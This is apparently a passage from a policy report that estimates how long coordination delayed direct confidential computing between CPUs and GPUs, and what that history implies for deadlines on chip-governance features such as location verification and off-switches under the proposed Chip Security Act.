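But demand is likely to grow as GPUs get faster. Yin and Wang report that in confidential mode vLLM lost about 10% of its throughput on the RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. A faster GPU finishes each step sooner, but communicating with the processor takes about as long as before. By the formula that fitted the B200 tests, these losses mean that confidential mode added 0.11 times the normal length of a step on the RTX PRO 6000 and 0.35 times on the B300. If the added time is the same on both GPUs, the B300's steps would be about a third as long as the RTX PRO 6000's. A GPU twice as fast as the B300 would then lose 41% with the same software. This projection is rough because Yin and Wang ran a newer version of vLLM on the B300 and most of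 their results come from single runs.

A bounce buffer also handles some customers' workloads badly. Large AI services often use one group of servers to process prompts and another to generate answers. The two groups exchange large amounts of intermediate data, normally through GPUDirect RDMA, which Nvidia blocks in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid expect that TDISP could make GPUDirect RDMA possible again, but only if both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, which would add another device to the coordination.

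Weak demand and slow coordination are hard to separate as causes of delay. If customers had pressed harder, Intel, AMD and Nvidia would probably have assigned more engineers and agreed on a joint date sooner.

### Security review

The direct path needs more careful review than the bounce buffer because a mistake in the new code could expose all of a virtual machine's private memory, including data the customer never meant to send to the GPU.

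The flaws in IDE show how coordination between vendors can cause delay. Intel's recommended fix for one of them was the production release of TDX Connect, which was still pending. Intel may have delayed that release to include the fix, but it has not confirmed this.

Security review is partly a result of using a shared standard. All three flaws came from rules that PCI-SIG had not spelled out, and several companies had to check their products and agree on a disclosure date. A private protocol could have had similar flaws, but one company could have corrected it without changing a public specification. However, fewer outsiders would have examined it.

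### What the shared standard saves

Coordination saves work by replacing many private projects with one public protocol, TDISP. Without it, each of m processor makers would have to work out a separate secure connection with each of n device makers, which would take m × n integrations. With a standard, each company builds its own part once, for a total of m + n implementations.

The saving from a standard depends on how many companies take part. Two processor makers and one GPU maker would need two private integrations or three implementations of a standard, so the standard would be more work. Four processor designs and five device makers would need 20 private integrations but only nine implementations of the standard. The four designs could be TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA and RISC-V's CoVE, and the devices could include network cards and storage drives as well as GPUs.

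Even with a standard, each pair still requires some work, because companies have to test their products together and TDISP leaves the processor's side to each processor maker. But Linux developers are already reusing each other's work. Williams wrote that a significant portion of the implementation is common to all vendors. In Kumar K.V's series for Arm, the first ten patches change shared code for security managers and the IOMMU rather than code specific to Arm.

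The delay for the first GPU is therefore a poor guide to how much time the standard adds overall. Most of the delay falls on Nvidia, Intel and AMD now, while later devices will get most of the benefit. A private connection between Nvidia and Intel might have reached customers sooner, but AMD's customers would have needed a separate one, as would every other maker's GPU.

Customers could also use the bounce buffer in the meantime, so coordination delayed a faster method but not confidential GPU computing as a whole.

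### The estimate and its assumptions

As of November 30, 2026, coordination has probably added between 6 and 15 months to the direct path. The estimate is 6 months if Nvidia working alone would have needed as long as it did for the H100's first confidential software, and 15 if it would have finished as quickly as it did with the B200's bounce buffer. The comparison with SEV-SNP gives a similar result of 6 to 9 months or more. AMD's feature took 16 months to get from chip to cloud, while the direct path has taken at least 22 months from the B200 or 25 from the EPYC 9005.

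The range depends on four assumptions:

- **The direct path is still unavailable.** If Nvidia has released it without adding it to its public lists, the delay is shorter. If not, it grows by a month every month.
- **Coordination explains the whole difference.** Weak demand and security review probably account for part of it, so the effect of coordination alone may be smaller.
- **The wait for new chips would have happened anyway.** If slow coordination made TDISP miss the H100's generation, it cost about two more years, for a total of up to 39 months. This is unlikely, because PCI-SIG started on TDISP too late for the H100.
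- **The comparisons are typical.** Protected PCIe and Azure's TDX service each took more than two years without a second chipmaker. If they are the better guides, coordination has not yet added any measurable time.

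## Lead times assumed in proposals for governing AI chips

Some policy researchers want AI chips to have features that let an outsider check or limit their use. A chip might prove which country it is in, report how much computation a training run used, or work only with a valid license. Several of these designs would reuse GPU attestation and confidential computing, so the time those took to go from specification to product can help in judging how soon the proposed features could arrive.

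The most urgent reason for governing AI chips is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 of them in 2024 and 2025. Other proposals have longer-term aims. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could verify how a cluster is connected and, if regulations allowed it, limit the number of chips in it.

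### What the proposals estimate

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the clearest estimate. CNAS proposed a security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip if it lacked up-to-date firmware or, where the rules required one, an operating license that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically.

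CNAS thought that AI chips already had some of the necessary parts and that the main difficulty was protecting them from owners who tamper with the hardware. It estimated that leading firms could solve this in 18 months to 4 years of technical work. In the meantime, a firmware update could add an early form of the license to exported chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives the order in which off-switches could be deployed, but no dates. It describes an off-switch in firmware as the fastest to deploy and proposes a more secure off-switch for upcoming generations of chips.

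US legislation sets more specific deadlines. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. A later version, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in the House as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows a year. It also accepts other ways to detect smuggling, including periodic audits and statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, so a company might comply without changing its chips.

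| Proposal | Feature | Lead time | Starting point | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Early operating license in firmware | "Short term" | Not specified | Chips already have some of the parts |
| CNAS, January 2024 | Security module that resists tampering | 18 months to 4 years | Serious work by leading firms | Hardware security is the main challenge |
| Original Senate bill, May 2025 | Location verification | 180 days | Enactment | Uses techniques feasible at enactment |
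| Original Senate bill, May 2025 | Additional mechanisms | Up to 3 years | Enactment | One year to assess, two to require |
| House amendment, June 2026 | A mechanism to detect diversion | 1 year | Enactment | Uses techniques feasible at enactment, after consultation |
| House amendment, June 2026 | Enhanced mechanisms, if Commerce wants them | Up to 4 years | Enactment | Two years to assess, two to require |

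The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on March 26, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Lawmakers then planned to attach it to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval this plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The final text was still unpublished on December 4, so its deadlines may differ from those in the table.

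### The 2024 forecast, almost three years later

If leading firms had started work when CNAS published its report, its estimate would have put the hardware's completion between July 2025 and January 2028. It is too early to call the estimate wrong, partly because CNAS estimated the effort required, not when anyone would begin.

CNAS was somewhat optimistic in describing much of the required functionality as "already widely deployed", including on leading AI chips. The H100 had the hardware for attestation and a protected mode, but Nvidia did not release production software for that mode until two months later, and Microsoft did not release its finished cloud service until six months after that.

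CNAS was right to warn that existing features needed hardening, because chipmakers do not typically design them to resist a well-resourced attacker in possession of the machine. The physical attacks on server memory that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 support this warning. Nvidia's assumption that nobody will open the H100's package is reasonable for most cloud customers, but not for chips held by smugglers.

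### A feature the GPU maker can add in firmware

Location verification is the best example of a feature that might work on existing chips. One method that the House amendment lists relies on a "landmark", a trusted server in a known place. Suppose a company has a license to use GPUs in Singapore, and there is a landmark in the same city:

1. The landmark sends a GPU a random number that it has never used before.
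2. The GPU signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and notes the time *t* between sending the number and receiving the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, so the GPU can be no farther away than:

distance = speed of light × *t* ÷ 2

A reply within 1 millisecond proves that the GPU is within 150 km of the landmark. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner could delay the reply to make the GPU seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key and using it in a computer near the landmark.

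Signals in real networks travel slower than light and take indirect routes, so an honest GPU will also seem farther away than it is. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China.

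GPUs since the H100 can already sign evidence with a secret key, so the new work would be mostly firmware, software and a network of landmarks. Nvidia released the B200's first confidential mode, which reused earlier software, 7 months after the chip shipped. The H100's was new and took 14 to 16 months. A one-year deadline falls between these figures. The original 180-day deadline was shorter than either, so it would have been realistic only if most of the software already existed.

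Nvidia's attempt to add confidential computing to the A100 through firmware is a less encouraging precedent. The feature entered preview in spring 2022 and was still in preview a year later.

Nvidia also has a product that does part of this job: Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring GPUs across data centers, which it announced in December 2025. The tool could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the tool. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia wants it to help combat smuggling. The tool covers 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has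 not said when the requirement will start. Even though Nvidia controls the tool, it took almost a year after announcing it to decide that some customers must use it.

### A feature that needs a new GPU

The more secure off-switch in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would need new silicon. Thousands of small security blocks built into the chip would each check independently whether the chip had current authorization, so defeating one would leave the others working. A firmware switch, by contrast, can have a single point of failure that a sophisticated physical attack could target.

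No GPU maker has a public schedule for such a design, but the GPU record allows a rough estimate. The B200 shipped 30 months after PCI-SIG finished TDISP, and Nvidia's single-GPU confidential modes needed another 7 to 16 months of software work after the chips shipped. Suppose that a company settled the design of an off-switch in December 2026 and took equally long:

| Step | Months | Finished |
|---|---|---|
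| Design to shipping chip | 30 | June 2029 |
| Shipping chip to production software | 7 to 16 | January to October 2030 |
| Total | 37 to 46 | |

The total is near the top of CNAS's range. It could be shorter, since Nvidia added confidential computing to the H100 late in its development. But thousands of blocks spread across a chip would probably be harder to add late, and missing one generation could add two years.

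By this estimate, the House amendment's schedule for enhanced mechanisms could also be too short. If the act became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2028 to choose the enhancements and until December 2030 to require them. A chipmaker that waited for the decision would have 24 months for work that took 37 to 46 months in the GPU record. Commerce could avoid this problem by choosing features that existing hardware supports or by announcing its plans early.

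The amendment seems to be written for the first option. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware.

### A feature that needs several companies to agree

CNAS also wanted AI developers to be able to prove details of a training run, such as how much computation or which dataset they used. This is much harder than proving where a chip is, because a large training run involves many servers. The software that selects the data also runs on the servers' CPUs, so a GPU's attestation report is not enough to identify the dataset.

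Suppose that a developer has promised to report the size of its largest training run, and an inspector wants to verify the figure without seeing the model. A system built on confidential computing might work like this:

1. The developer runs an agreed training program in a confidential virtual machine on every server.
2. Each virtual machine checks its GPUs and produces signed evidence of its own software.
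3. The program counts the operations and computes a fingerprint of the data.
4. The inspector checks the signatures against values from the processor maker and the GPU maker, then reads the totals.

A small version could probably run on today's hardware, using bounce buffers and up to eight GPUs in one server. A large version would normally use GPUDirect RDMA between servers, which Nvidia blocks in confidential mode. Nvidia could probably restore it only by using the direct path.

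An inspector could therefore wait for work already under way, but that work has been slow. In November 2026, 52 months after PCI-SIG finished TDISP, still no public cloud service offered a direct path to an Nvidia GPU. If a treaty needed an entirely new standard, the better comparison would be the 83 months since DMTF published the first version of SPDM. The same interval from December 2026 ends in November 2033.

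None of the lead times in the table above covers this kind of feature. CNAS estimated that hardening a chip would take up to four years, and noted that only a few countries would have to coordinate because so few make the most advanced chips. But the direct path has taken longer than four years, even though most of the main companies involved are American.

### The case for moving quickly

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that most of the technology already exists. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of it, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about the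 conversation, according to Newsroom America. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites prototypes of location verification on the H100.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, disagreed in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location verification would create vulnerabilities that attackers could use against the systems the chips power.

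The fund replies that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The House amendment says only that nothing in its text directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip or meaningfully undermines its security, which is weaker than a ban.

The industry's worry about new flaws is reasonable, because nobody disclosed the flaws in IDE for five years. But a location check needs far less new code than the direct path, and it need not give anyone access to a customer's data. The H100 prototypes and Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds also make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. However, the H100's confidential mode showed that a prototype is a long way from a supported product.

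### The case for allowing several years

A feature released quickly may catch only careless smugglers. An owner with enough skill and time could attack the firmware or extract a key, so a government that relaxed its export rules because it trusted the chips could end up worse off. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* and CNAS both accept that firmware could come first, but call for stronger hardware before anyone relies on such a feature against a determined opponent.

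Supporters of quick deployment can answer that weak hardware is still useful alongside inspections. CNAS itself suggested making chips tamper-evident as a middle step, so an inspector could see whether someone had opened one. This works only if the inspector sees the right chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the act calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

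Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to waiting a year for basic mechanisms and up to four for better ones, given how fast AI is advancing. The deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner. However, finishing the rules faster would make a new chip arrive sooner only if chipmakers were waiting for those rules before starting their designs.

Much of the disagreement about timing comes from treating software and hardware features as if they took equally long to develop. The GPU record supports an estimate of about a year for a software feature that reports a chip's location, and three to four years for new hardware that can resist tampering by its owner. A realistic deadline for the software feature would therefore be far too short for the hardware.

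### Where the comparison with confidential computing fails

Customers wanted confidential computing because it protects their own data, and some accept slower transfers to get it. Location verification, however, mostly benefits a government, and an off-switch could leave the owner unable to use an expensive chip. Chipmakers may therefore put less effort into these features, and owners may refuse to install them.

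Releasing hardware first and its software later is common in the GPU record, but it would be risky for a governance feature. Nvidia released the software for the H100's confidential mode more than a year after it began selling the chip. Customers who wanted that mode installed the update, but a smuggler would not install a governance update. The feature therefore needs to be in place before export, or the chip has to stop working without the update. Millions of chips already in use might never get the feature.

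In confidential computing, the customer enforces the check by withholding data if it fails. When a chip fails to prove its location, however, someone has to investigate, and the failure might be due to a broken network connection. The House amendment allows a company reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before it must report the failure, which is sensible but also gives smugglers more time.

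Government procedure adds steps that no GPU feature went through. Under the House amendment, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and finish them within a year. That leaves 95 days to collect comments and write the final version. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to take the equivalent of ten full-time employees. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed too great a burden on American companies and if foreign competitors were selling enough chips without them.

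But a legal requirement could make a governance feature arrive faster than the GPU record suggests. Weak demand may be one reason the direct path is late, and a company that cannot export a chip without a certain feature has a strong reason to finish that feature. CNAS proposed using this incentive by promising chipmakers access to certain export markets if they built the security features. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about export controls. The timing suggests that political pressure can speed up a feature few customers asked for, at least when one company can deliver it in software. Such pressure would do less to help several companies agree on a shared design.
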